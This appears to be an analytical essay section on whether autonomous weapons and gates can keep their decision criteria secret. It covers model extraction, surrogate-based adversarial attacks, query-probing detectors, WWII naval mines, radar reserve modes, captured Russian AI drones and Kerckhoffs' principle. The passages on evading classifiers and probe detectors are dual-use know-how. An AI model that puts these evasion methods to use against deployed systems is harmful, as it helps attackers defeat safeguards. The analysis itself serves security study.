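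A year later the same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), carried out the whole attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They extracted four small trained networks from labels alone, the first time anyone had done this for trained networks of this kind. Each copy agreed with the original on over 98% of random test inputs. The networks had only four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, yet the smaller ones took about 5 billion queries each, or roughly 160 years at one query a second, and the larger ones took about 106 billion. The attacker also had to know the network's layout and be able to submit any input at high precision, which rules out inputs that have to pass through a camera.

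Approximate copies can take far fewer queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) covers attacks on object detectors and a single-query attack on an image-translation model. But a copy's quality depends on the queries. In experiments reported in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the attacker queried a medical image classifier with pictures very unlike its training data, and the copies were only 37% and 40% accurate.

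### Practising on a surrogate

An adversary with a good enough surrogate may not need to probe the target, since models trained on similar data often fail on the same inputs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies such attackers and states in its subtitle that robust models "become better attackers", but Fenaux and colleagues found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and its usefulness.

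Using several surrogates helps, because an alteration that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured this with up to 64 image classifiers. They set a demanding goal: the target had to give one particular wrong answer, such as "ship". The success rate rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates *T*:

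success rate = *α* log *T* + *C*,

where *α* and *C* depend on the target and the task. Each doubling therefore adds about the same amount, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. Even so, larger collections raised success against models with adversarial training by more than 20%. With surrogates of a different type, which match images to text, Liu and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4o, a commercial model whose parameters they couldn't see.

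These results weaken the case for secrecy, but they may overstate the danger to a gate. The classifiers Liu and colleagues used and the standard ones they attacked all came from public sources and were trained on the same image collection, ImageNet. A military model trained on private photographs might share fewer weaknesses with them. The attacks also controlled individual pixels. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) criticises several studies for testing altered images at a numerical precision that ordinary picture files don't preserve. If rounding can affect an attack, dust and changing light probably affect it more. The review lists targeted attacks, stronger defences and realistic conditions among the remaining challenges.

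An attacker can also combine the two approaches by training a surrogate on the target's answers. Kumar and Mehta report that Papernot and colleagues did this with three commercial services. Images they altered using the surrogates misled the services 84%, 89% and 96% of the time.

Surrogates can also reduce the number of trials without eliminating them. If a disguise that works on the surrogate has a 40% chance of working at the gate, three different disguises give a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) that at least one works. That assumes the disguises fail independently, which is optimistic when all three come from the same surrogate.

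### Trials with real vehicles

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which features the rule uses, can submit any input and faces a rule that doesn't change. All three assumptions can fail at a gate. For example, if the gate also checks for the sound of an ambulance's engine, a lorry with all ten known cues might never get in, and the tester would have no accepted vehicle to start from.

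Trials also have drawbacks for the tester, and refusals are usually worse than admissions because guards search a refused lorry and may arrest the driver. In the ten-trial method, the number of refusals equals the number of cues in the final disguise, since a cue is kept only if the gate refused the vehicle without it. Finding a disguise of three cues therefore takes three refusals and seven admissions.

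Halving a range is less considerate of drivers. A tester who can afford only a few refusals has to start with widths that are likely to pass and work down more cautiously. With *n* trials and at most *r* refusals, the tester can distinguish 1 + *n* + C(*n*, 2) + … + C(*n*, *r*) possible thresholds, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. For 1,000 possible thresholds this gives:

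| Refusals the tester can afford | Trials needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| No limit | 10 |

Making refusals expensive therefore protects the threshold well only against someone who can't afford a second one.

Real sensors also make mistakes. If mud or bad light reverses one answer in ten at random, the chance that ten answers are all correct is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Running each trial three times and taking the majority raises this to 75%, but requires 30 trials. Running each five times raises it to 92%, but requires 50. Repetition doesn't help if the same mud causes the same mistake every time. A designer could also add random errors deliberately, but the agent would then misjudge some real ambulances.

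Someone testing a weapon may lose whatever it attacks. Each trial of an artillery shell also requires another shell of the same type, unless a captured one makes live trials unnecessary.

### Noticing the probes

Sending many trials may also reveal that someone is probing the agent. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in a critical review also titled *Adversarial Learning*, argue that some research on probing ignores this. They say attackers who send random inputs are easy to catch because those inputs look nothing like what honest users send, and even ten together would look suspicious. They add that probing can be expensive and may have to finish before the defender retrains the model.

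Careful attackers start from realistic inputs instead. *When Not to Classify* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2018) tests a way to detect such an attack on a network that reads handwritten digits. The attacker started with 150 genuine images, trained a surrogate model on them, and altered them step by step to explore where the network's answer changed. The number of new queries doubled at each stage, from 150 to 2,400.

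The detector uses activity inside the network to give each image a suspicion score, which is high when the image is unusual for the class the network assigned and typical of another. One odd image is weak evidence, so Wang and colleagues combined the scores from a batch. When they averaged the scores, performance levelled off at an ROC AUC of about 0.95, meaning that a random batch of probes would score higher than a random honest batch about 95% of the time. They got better results by splitting each batch into groups of five and flagging the batch if any group looked suspicious.

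The weakness of this detection method is its reliance on batches. Wang and colleagues compared batches made up entirely of probes with batches of honest images. An attacker who sends one probe a week, or shares the probes among many people, would mix them with honest traffic. If 200 vehicles a day pass through the gate, ten weekly probes are ten vehicles among 14,000. Each probe also looks like an ambulance with something missing, and real ambulances sometimes have broken sirens.

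Other detectors keep a history of queries and look for ones that are too similar. One of these, Blacklight, has reduced the success of some leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). Similarity is a useful warning sign when an attack needs thousands of nearly identical images, but a poor one at a gate where real ambulances look much alike. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) measures a defence by how many accounts an attacker must create to succeed, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get another account. According to the same paper, this approach can't detect an attacker who works entirely on a surrogate.

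It may be better to hide the detector than the decision criteria. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, think it plausible that an attacker would fully know the classifier, but less plausible that they would also know any detector used with it. A detector that only alerts guards, like Swire's hidden camera, gives the tester no reaction to learn from.

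### When a secret outlasts the testing

Whether hidden criteria survive depends on how many trials an attacker needs, how quickly and cheaply they can make them, and when the criteria change. Let *N* be the number of trials needed, *f* the number per week that the attacker can make without being caught, and *T* the number of weeks before the criteria change. The secret lasts if

*N*/*f* ≥ *T*.

If the attacker can finish sooner, probing may still not be worth the cost. Let *s* be the average cost of a trial, *V* the value of getting through once, and *g* the number of times per week the attacker would use the disguise. Probing doesn't pay if

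*Ns* ≥ *gV*(*T* − *N*/*f*).

Suppose the gate uses ten cues, and an attacker can make two trials a week at 20 units each. Ten trials take five weeks and cost 200 units. A hospital that moves every three weeks, with new criteria each time, is safe from this attacker. If it keeps the same criteria for a twelve-week winter, the attacker has seven weeks left to use the disguise. A supplier who gains 100 units from one delivery a week would make 700 in that time, more than the trials cost. A bomber who wants to get in once, for a gain of 100, would lose by probing, but could buy what the supplier learned.

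Detection helps even if it only forces people to be careful. If the supplier must slow to one trial a week, learning the disguise takes ten weeks. The remaining two weeks are worth 200 units, which is what the trials cost.

*T* has to run until the disguise stops working, which may be long after the hospital rewrites the score sheet. If the new sheet changes every weight but paint and lights are still enough to get in, the attacker has nothing new to learn. Sharing a sheet among fifty hospitals also speeds up the testing. Attackers who can make two trials a week at each gate can together make 100 a week and finish all ten trials in less than a day.

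## Working out hidden criteria from captured machines and battlefield observation

An enemy who captures a machine can examine its criteria directly, without running trials. Even without capturing one, the enemy may learn a good deal by observing what the machines attack and what they ignore. Naval mines provide the longest record of both methods.

An influence mine explodes when it senses a nearby ship, without needing contact. It responds to cues such as the magnetism of a steel hull, engine noise and the slight drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship. Its decision criteria are which cues it uses, how strong each must be and the timing. *Mine Warfare History and Technology* (Hartmann, 1975) lists resistance to deception among the basic requirements of a mine, because an enemy will try to set it off artificially.

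### The magnetic mine of 1939

Germany entered the Second World War with a magnetic mine that aircraft could drop by parachute into harbour approaches. Once the mine had settled on the seabed, clockwork adjusted springs until a magnetic needle balanced in the local magnetic field. A steel ship passing overhead upset the balance and set off the mine. According to Hartmann, the Germans assumed the British would be helpless against it for at least a year or two.

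Germany kept the workings of its magnetic mines secret for about two months in 1939. *Damn the Torpedoes* (Melia 1991), a history of American mine clearance, describes how a ship sank inexplicably that September in a channel that British minesweepers had already swept. More losses followed. Minesweepers at the time cut the cables that held floating mines in place, which had no effect on mines lying on the bottom. The British correctly suspected magnetic mines and added magnets to their sweep cables. In November they found an intact mine that the Germans had dropped by mistake on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary. Experts from the Royal Navy's mine school took it apart and began designing countermeasures to suit its settings. The sinkings had suggested that the mines responded to a ship's magnetism, but the British needed to examine a mine to learn how it measured that magnetism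 and how strong the magnetism had to be to set it off.

The British could quickly make use of a single mine because they had been working on the problem for twenty years. Between the wars they had measured the magnetic fields of ships, built their own magnetic mines and developed ways to reduce a ship's field. Hartmann reports that the Germans knew nothing of the British work on countermeasures. The German estimate of a year or two was therefore a guess about how much the British already knew, and anyone relying on secrecy has to make a similar guess about their enemy.

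The countermeasures used both kinds of spoofing. Degaussing suppresses the cue by using electric coils fitted to a ship to cancel its magnetic field. The "LL" sweep imitates the cue. A degaussed vessel tows two floating cables of different lengths and passes a current through the seawater between their ends. This creates a magnetic field like a large ship's, far enough behind the vessel for the mine to explode harmlessly. The British also tried wooden boats towing magnetised iron bars, with some success. They tried low-flying bombers carrying huge magnetised coils too, but Melia considers the bombers ineffective.

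The mine remained expensive to counter even after its secret was known. Hartmann puts the cost of degaussing nearly 13,000 ships in the United States at about $300 million, or roughly $23,000 a ship. Losing the secret also gave Germany's enemies a weapon. The British sent a recovered mine to the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory in 1940, and the Americans manufactured a copy. American submarines laid 160 of these copies in Asian waters from October 1942, and the mines sank six ships and damaged six more almost immediately.

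### Ship counters, delays and booby traps

German designers responded to the sweeping by making the mine's reactions harder to interpret. They added a ship counter, which let between one and sixteen ships pass before the mine exploded. Until the counter was added, a sweep that set nothing off was good evidence that a channel was clear. Sixteen sweeps in a row would fail to set off a mine that was set to let sixteen ships pass, and the mine could still sink the next ship.

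An arming delay has a similar effect. It keeps the mine inert for a set time after it reaches the water, so sweeping during that time achieves nothing. Hartmann lists the features of later American mines as including delays, ship counters, adjustable sensitivity and timers that eventually disabled the mine.

Ship counters and delay timers make probing a mine slower even when the enemy knows exactly how they work. They also weaken the mine as a weapon, because a counter set to sixteen lets sixteen enemy ships through unharmed, and a week's delay leaves the area unprotected for that week.

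Germany also introduced mines that responded to sound, and others that exploded only when they detected magnetic and acoustic signals at once. The British towed noisemakers to set off the acoustic mines, but had to produce both signals together to set off the combined mines. Recovering a mine was still the best way to find out which kind it was. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on captured mines, examiners can read off a mine's ship-counter and sensitivity settings. But if crews set each mine differently, examiners can't work out the ship count set on one mine by examining another.

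The Germans therefore tried to prevent recovery. On 11 June 1942 a booby trap killed Ensign John Howard, an American officer helping a British colleague to disarm a mine at Corton Sands in England. The mine was of a known type, but neither man knew that the Germans had altered it. The Naval Historical Society of Australia describes mines off Normandy that combined a light-sensitive booby trap with a device meant to destroy the mine. Cutting the wires in the usual way would certainly have killed the disposal team, so they removed the whole mechanism chamber intact for later study.

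The traps made recovery slower and more dangerous, but disposal teams went on recovering new types throughout the war. It is much harder to establish how many mines the traps destroyed before anyone could study them, so the successful recoveries probably make the traps look less effective than they were.

### The mine Germany held back

The obvious alternative is to hold the machine back until it matters most. Melia reports that Germany did this with its "Oyster" pressure mine, developed in 1940. The mine fired when the water pressure above it fell by the equivalent of at least two inches of water for at least seven seconds, roughly the effect of a 120-foot ship passing at ten knots. The German naval staff kept it out of service for most of the war because they feared the Allies would recover one, learn to counter it and use the design against German ships. In early 1944 Hitler personally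 ordered 4,000 of them laid around Normandy, Le Havre and Cherbourg to obstruct an invasion.

Melia was writing about American mine clearance, so his account of the German motive deserves more caution than his dates. Hartmann confirms that the German mine appeared only in 1944, but doesn't give a motive for the delay. He also says that the US Navy held back its own pressure mine until very late in the war for fear that the enemy would learn its secrets and copy it. The German navy would have had the same reason to wait, which makes Melia's account plausible.

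For much of the war, US policy opposed laying any mine that the United States couldn't sweep itself, so part of the fear was that an enemy would copy a mine and the US would be unable to sweep the copies. Hiding a pressure mine's settings would have done little to relieve that fear, because a competent enemy needed only the idea of such a mine to start building one.

The delay preserved only some of the surprise. Early intelligence led Allied planners to expect mainly contact mines off Normandy. But the British already had information about possible pressure mines, and in early 1944 it prompted the head of the US Navy to order work on countermeasures. American scientists took only sixteen days to develop a large towed barge that imitated a ship's effect on water pressure, although it couldn't protect the vessel towing it. Ships could also slow down, as the British believed the mines would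 not fire beneath a ship moving at four knots. The British used statistical analysis to estimate safe speeds for different types of ship.

Knowing how the mine worked did not quickly lead to a satisfactory way of sweeping it. The National Maritime Museum's *Ships Cover for 'Oyster' mine countermeasures*, a file of British papers, runs from June 1944 to December 1952, by which time the mine's basic principle had been known for at least eight years.

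### Radar modes reserved for war

Armed forces apply the same idea to radar. A radar has to transmit to work, so anyone within range can record its signals in peacetime. Air forces collect these recordings in libraries. An aircraft's warning receiver compares each signal it picks up with the library, identifies the radar and helps select a way to jam it.

A wartime reserve mode is a way of operating a radar that its owner avoids using in peacetime. It might use different frequencies, a different pulse pattern or a different method of separating real echoes from jamming. When the radar switches to it in war, the enemy's receiver has no matching entry in its library, so it may misidentify the radar or fail to recognise it. The enemy may also choose jamming that no longer works.

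This protects the mode from eavesdroppers, but crews have to train on it in simulators or behind shielding, and its designers can't find out how a real opponent would respond. A mode built into the equipment can also be captured with it. In February 1942 British paratroopers landed at Bruneval in occupied France, dismantled a German radar and took its main parts to England with a captured technician. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the analysis led to the use of chaff, strips of reflective material that fill a radar screen with false echoes.

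There is little public evidence of how long reserve modes remain effective once an enemy has met them, but the time is probably falling. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) studied how the US Air Force updates the software that aircraft use against enemy radars and jammers. They concluded that countering the most advanced threats requires updates within seconds to minutes, much faster than the existing process was designed for. If aircraft can achieve this, a reserve mode might work for only part of one engagement, far less than the two months that the British needed, even with luck, in 1939.

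### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

A drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry its recognition software, so an enemy who captures the drone intact gets the software too.

In February 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, found an unfamiliar computer in a captured Molniya, a cheap Russian drone. Lenta.ru's *В Минобороны Украины описали новую разработку России словами «противник прогрессирует»* (2026) quotes him as saying that it was an artificial intelligence module for recognising targets, but that he did not yet understand what it did in the drone. The computer sat between a camera and a radio modem, so a human operator could still have been involved.

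By the beginning of July, the Molniya had appeared without a radio. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports Beskrestnov's account of one that struck a Ukrainian site carrying only a camera and a computer. He had previously seen this arrangement only on another Russian drone, the V2U, which he believed Russia was using to train its neural network.

The strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia followed on 6 July. Most of the public details come from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Meduza, The Insider and the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* all draw on it, so their agreement does not independently confirm those details.

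According to these accounts, operators launched the drone towards a petrol station and left it to choose its final aim point. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its software could recognise objects such as propane tanks, but the drone never reached one. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The drone apparently didn't mistake them for a target, so better recognition software might not have saved them.

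Some of the Molniyas sent against Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and remained largely intact. Inside, investigators found unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Meduza reports that experts could view the terrain images that helped the drones stay on course and examine code showing what kinds of object they had been trained to attack. Russia had begun testing autonomous Molniyas over the city in May, so the list of targets stayed secret for less than four months, and perhaps much less, since the Ukrainians had no reason to publish their findings immediately.

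An investigator may know that a drone attacks propane tanks without knowing how it recognises them. It might rely on their rounded ends, their colour or the shadow underneath. But the module must also contain the recognition model, and an investigator who can run it can test these possibilities by showing it thousands of pictures and seeing which ones it labels as tanks. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the Ukrainians did this.

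The defences in Zaporizhzhia include plastic sheeting around propane tanks and roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting. The netting works whatever criteria the drone's software uses to select targets. So do interceptor drones, which brought down AI-equipped Molniyas for the first time in late June, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *У компанії "Генерал Черешня" заявили про перші успішні ураження російського безпілотника "Молнія*. That report relies on a statement by the interceptors' manufacturer. Only the sheeting depends on a theory about the drone's criteria, and nobody has published figures on whether it works.

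### What encryption would have protected

Encrypting the module would have made it much harder to read the terrain images, target list and recognition model from a powered-off computer. Investigators would then have had to rely on a surrogate, and attacks that did so were less successful in tests by Serrano and colleagues.

Encryption would not have hidden the missing antenna, the camera, the make of the computer or what the drones attacked. 24 Канал's *В Запорожье внедряют систему защиты АЗС* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from 25 June, describes petrol stations in the city installing their own protection eleven days before the fatal strike. It doesn't say that the earlier attacks involved artificial intelligence, and the owners didn't need to know, because they could see that petrol stations were in danger. Without the code, though, they might not have known whether a drone was programmed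 to target the tanks, the pumps or the roof, and so where to put the sheeting.

Encryption also needs a key, and a drone flying without a radio can't receive one in flight. If the module stores the key and unlocks itself whenever it starts, investigators may be able to switch it on and show pictures to its camera. They wouldn't be able to read the model, but they could test it on a bench as often as they liked, running thousands of trials that would be impractical with real drones.

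A safer design would have the ground crew enter the key before launch and keep the unlocked model only in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. An enemy might still recover something from a drone that crashed with its battery connected, but not from most wrecks. A more reliable fuze would also help, since the most useful wrecks came from drones that failed to explode.

### Stripes, mannequins and decoys

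Ukraine's drones face similar attempts at deception. In June 2026 RFE/RL reported that Russian forces were painting zebra stripes on trucks as Ukraine attacked supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of the drones used in these attacks, the American-made Hornet, can reportedly dive on a vehicle that an operator has selected, sometimes after software has flagged it.

The Russians didn't need a captured Hornet to come up with the idea, because green paint and the "Z" symbol on their vehicles would be obvious cues for recognition software to learn. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, expected stripes to make recognition less reliable if the training pictures contain no striped trucks. De Cubber also noted that military software has to stay narrow. A system trained to attack military buses shouldn't generalise to school buses, but the same narrowness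 may make unusual paint more effective.

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin thought the paint might work better than many people realise, but not for long. Engineers could retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern. One truck had already appeared with black-and-white swirls. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, said Ukraine was adapting continuously but declined to give details.

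RFE/RL gives no data on the paint's effect, which would be difficult to measure. The Brave1 spokesperson said a human always authorises a strike, and a human can easily recognise a striped truck. The paint would help mainly if an operator watching several drones looked only at vehicles the software had flagged.

Mannequins imitate a cue rather than suppressing one as stripes do. *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, a November report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes uniformed mannequins in pickup trucks beside imitation machine guns. They resemble the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones, and are probably meant to attract strikes that would otherwise hit something valuable. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether they succeed.

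Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, is similarly careful, describing the effect of deception on automated classifiers as a proposal and not something he has observed. He does report a successful probe of people. While working in a command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025, he made a fake radio call pretending to be in a trench whose ownership was uncertain. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed soldiers coming out to check the trench, which revealed that the Russians held it and were listening to Ukrainian radio. Maurin has since founded a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial reason to make stronger claims about deception.

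He expects a fake signature to work best when a system first encounters it. A system trained on confirmed examples can learn to label the fake correctly. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* goes further and states that software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. It adds that recognition models need continuous updates based on real conditions as enemies get better at evading them. Both claims can be true, because software that recognises last month's decoys may still fail on a new one.

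The evidence is better for decoys that imitate a cue the other side can't safely ignore. Maurin describes unarmed Russian drones fitted with a lens that makes them look like armed ones on radar. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has known about these decoys for years, but a defender who can't tell which drone is armed may still have to shoot at both. Ukraine responded partly by developing interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, which made shooting at the wrong target much cheaper.

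### How use spends a secret

Every mine that misses the water and every drone that fails to explode gives the enemy another chance to study it. Secrecy is therefore like a stock that use runs down. Let *a* be the chance that a single use gives the enemy enough to work out the criteria. If the uses are independent, the chance that the secret survives *n* of them is

(1 − *a*)ⁿ.

Even if each mine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing its mechanism, the chance that none of 4,000 mines reveals it is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%.

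The enemy still needs time to turn the discovery into a countermeasure. If the deployer uses *u* machines a week and the countermeasure takes *d* weeks to develop after the discovery, the expected number used before it arrives is

1/*a* + *ud*.

The first term is the average number of uses up to the discovery, and the second is the number of uses while the enemy develops a countermeasure. Suppose one mine in 200 reveals the secret and the countermeasure takes eight weeks.

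| Mines laid per week | Expected number laid before the countermeasure arrives |
|---|---|
| 10 | 280 |
| 100 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 4,200 |

Laying mines faster puts more of them in the water before the countermeasure appears, without increasing the number the enemy needs before finding one it can learn from. This is a reason to save a secret weapon until there are enough to use all at once, as Germany apparently did with the pressure mine.

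Waiting also carries a risk, because a secret can get out before the weapon is used. The British learned of a possible German pressure mine before the Normandy landings, and the Americans had developed one independently. After the landings, a British commando unit seized an arsenal near Paris containing experimental German mines and torpedoes. The people who build a weapon may also be unreliable. Royal Navy specialists once opened a German magnetic mine and found that someone at the factory had sabotaged it and painted a Star of David inside. A weapon held in reserve sinks no ships, and if its secret has a 20% chance of getting out each year, the chance that it lasts four years is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

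With cheap drones, the enemy's response time matters far more than the chance of capture. Interfax-Ukraine puts Russian launches of autonomous Molniya drones at up to ten a day. If one in ten landed with a readable module, the Ukrainians would get their first after ten flights on average, or about a day at that rate. If they then needed eight weeks to find and install a countermeasure, the Russians would make another 560 flights before it was ready. Encryption that made readable modules ten times rarer would add only 90 flights to the total of 570, while doubling the time needed for a countermeasure would add 560.

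Retraining can restore some of the secrecy if the old disguises no longer work on the retrained machine. How quickly a deployer can change its criteria depends on the machine. A hospital that loses one gate to the enemy can write new score sheets for the other forty-nine that evening, and an air force can load new software into drones waiting on the ground, but a navy cannot update 4,000 mines already on the seabed.

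## Kerckhoffs' principle and criteria that work even when known

An enemy who captured one copy of a nineteenth-century army's codebook could use it against everyone who held the others. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs described the kind of cipher that would avoid this problem. He listed six requirements, some of them purely practical, such as that the cipher should work over the telegraph and that one person should be able to operate it. The second requirement, now called Kerckhoffs' principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands.

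Kerckhoffs was talking about codebooks, tables and machines, not the key. He worried that if too many people held a secret system, any battle that one of them took part in could give it away, even if no clerk turned traitor. The need for secrecy also meant that, in practice, only commanders-in-chief could use ciphers. He wanted the war ministry to choose a system that military schools could teach openly, and he didn't mind if neighbouring countries copied it.

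Kerckhoffs meant these requirements for an army whose commanders all need the same system for an unlimited time. He thought many ingenious schemes would do for a few people exchanging letters for a while. He also answered an argument much like the one for hiding a drone's criteria during a two-hour flight. Some officers held that orders in war need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for longer, such as a besieged commander's report to a relieving army. An enemy who has broken one message can also immediately read every later one in the same key. Likewise, an enemy who has worked out one drone's criteria knows those of every drone that shares them.

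The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system" (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). He considered this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because enemies eventually find out how a system works. He also pointed out that the assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because if the enemy doesn't know which of three ciphers an army is using, that choice can count as part of the key. Hidden decision criteria can also count as a key, which raises the question of how well they work as one.

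### Criteria as a key

A key is a good thing to keep secret because it is hard to guess, quick to replace and separate from the design, and because using it doesn't reveal it.

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it came. The gate's weights and threshold could be any numbers, but they matter only in determining which combinations of its three cues open it. If an extra cue never counts against a vehicle, only 18 rules are possible, excluding a gate that always opens and one that never does. Even for a learned model with millions of parameters, secrecy protects less than it does for a key, because an attacker doesn't need the exact values. In tests by Serrano and colleagues, attacks computed on a different model still fooled deepfake detectors about two times in three.

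Kerckhoffs' third requirement was that users should be able to change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people often forget this part. A computer can generate a new key in a fraction of a second, although getting it to everyone takes longer. Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys essential but warned against relying on it during a long campaign. Replacing a learned model is much slower because engineers have to collect pictures, train the model, check that it still recognises real ambulances and install it. The old disguise may also work on the new model, whereas a new key has nothing in common with the old one.

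Each ambulance can have its own key even if all of them use the same published design, so stealing one key doesn't compromise the others. But fifty gates with the same recognition model share a single secret, and learning it from one gate exposes them all. A machine that works without a radio link also has to carry its model on board, so the model can be captured along with the machine, as happened with drones in Ukraine.

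Criteria differ most from cryptographic keys in how hard they are to keep secret once they are used. An enemy can record millions of messages signed with a good signature scheme without learning the key. But a gate reveals something about its criteria every time it approves or refuses something.

The score sheet is more like a key than the learned model is, because the hospital can store it separately and rewrite it in an evening. Its main weakness is that it is easy to guess, though the hospital could partly fix this by choosing at random among many sheets. Petitcolas draws a general lesson from Kerckhoffs that a security system should have few secrets, and that they should be easy to replace, because any secret may leak.

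### Pavlovic's objection

Pavlovic (2011) disputes the principle in *Gaming security by obscurity*. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power, so a cipher can be safe if breaking it would take too long. But cryptography assumes no limit on their ingenuity, so designers expect that if a fast attack exists, someone will find it. Pavlovic asks why designers should treat every attacker as an all-powerful programmer.

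Pavlovic compares security to a card game. A player's cards correspond to the key, and habits such as caution or recklessness correspond to the design. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, players would rely only on hiding their cards, but poker players also hide their habits and study everyone else's. He concludes that defenders can improve their odds by studying attackers and obscuring their own methods.

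Pavlovic illustrates this with a game in which two players with equal forces push against each other's borders. A defender who only pushes back eventually loses, because the attacker can see where the defence is weakest. A defender who gives up some ground and watches the attacker move into it wins in the long run. Pavlovic admits that the model is crude and that its attacker always takes the bait. The game also supports only half of his conclusion, since the defender wins by learning about the attacker, not by hiding anything, so it is a better argument for silently alerting guards inside the hospital than for hiding the score sheet.

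He also proposes making attacks hard to think of. He imagines a system that nobody could break without also producing a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. Finding the attack would be nearly as hard as finding the proof, even if running it were easy. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle, because Pavlovic assumes that the attacker can read the system's code. Perception models are far from this ideal, because an attacker can find disguises by running a standard search program that works on one model after another.

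Pavlovic concedes that reverse engineering usually works too well for anyone to rely on its being hard. A hidden program is harder to protect than encrypted data because it has to run while staying unreadable. Film companies encrypted DVDs to prevent copying, but each disc had to contain the key so that people could watch it. The encryption was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key in 18 seconds by trying every possibility.

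His best example of successful obscurity is a child-proof lock, which has no key, only a mechanism that a toddler can't work out. It works because toddlers' abilities are limited in a predictable way. The hospital might be able to make a similar assumption about the supplier with the tinned food, but not about an army.

### Secrecy as an extra layer

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, designers should make a system safe even if the enemy has the design, but they don't have to publish it. Many people who accept this still keep the details secret, reasoning that one more obstacle can't hurt.

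Whether that is right depends on how safe the machine would be without secrecy. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that an attack succeeds when the attacker knows the criteria, and *p*ₕ the chance when they are hidden. Secrecy reduces the attacker's chances by *p*ₖ − *p*ₕ for as long as it lasts. If the hospital would still use the gate at *p*ₖ, secrecy is an extra layer of protection. For the painted lorry, hiding the threshold reduced the driver's estimated chance from 100% to about 56%. No hospital would knowingly run a gate that let in every painted lorry, so secrecy is the only protection in that case.

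Secrecy can also affect who finds a flaw first. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) built what they describe as the first game-theoretic models of this. In their models, hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Some report what they find so that the owner can fix it, while others exploit it or sell it. Both groups are equally skilled, but exploiting a flaw usually pays more than reporting it. Hackers incur a cost to examine a closed system but not an open one.

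The cost of examining a closed system mainly discourages the people who would report a flaw. Suppose examining the system costs 30 units, reporting a flaw is worth 40 and exploiting it is worth 200. If an honest hacker and an equally skilled criminal both look, each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. The honest hacker can expect 20, which doesn't cover the cost, while the criminal can expect 100. The honest hacker therefore stays away, and only the criminal examines the system.

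Park and Park prove that, given enough hackers, an open system is more likely than a closed one to have its flaws found first by someone who will report them. The number needn't be very large. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%. The proof requires at least a few honest hackers who can examine the open system for free, and it doesn't automatically extend to cases where everyone has to pay a little.

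A bigger problem for autonomous agents is that Park and Park assume an owner can fix a flaw once it is reported. The hospital can fix a bad score sheet in an evening, but there may be no complete fix for a camera that altered images can fool. Publishing that weakness might help attackers more than anyone else. The result also depends on honest outsiders wanting to help, and they are probably more likely to help a hospital than the maker of an attack drone.

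Secrecy can also make owners careless. Park and Park don't model this, but they quote a security writer's 2004 account that software companies denied bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them until people began publishing them routinely. A hospital could easily fall into the same habit. Transponders cost money, hiding the score sheet is free, and as long as nobody has driven a bomb through the gate, hiding the sheet appears to be working. Hiding it as an extra layer does no harm if the hospital still tests the gate as though the sheet had leaked and pays for any repairs the tests show are needed.

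### Putting the secret in the cue

The hospital can safely publish its whole score sheet if getting through the gate depends on a cue that requires a key. Suppose each ambulance has a transponder with its own private key, which it uses to sign messages. A matching public key lets anyone check the signatures but not produce them. The exchange at the gate has three steps:

1. The gate sends its name and a random number that it has never used before.
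2. The transponder adds the time and the ambulance's registration number, signs the whole message and returns it with a certificate from the health authority that vouches for its public key.
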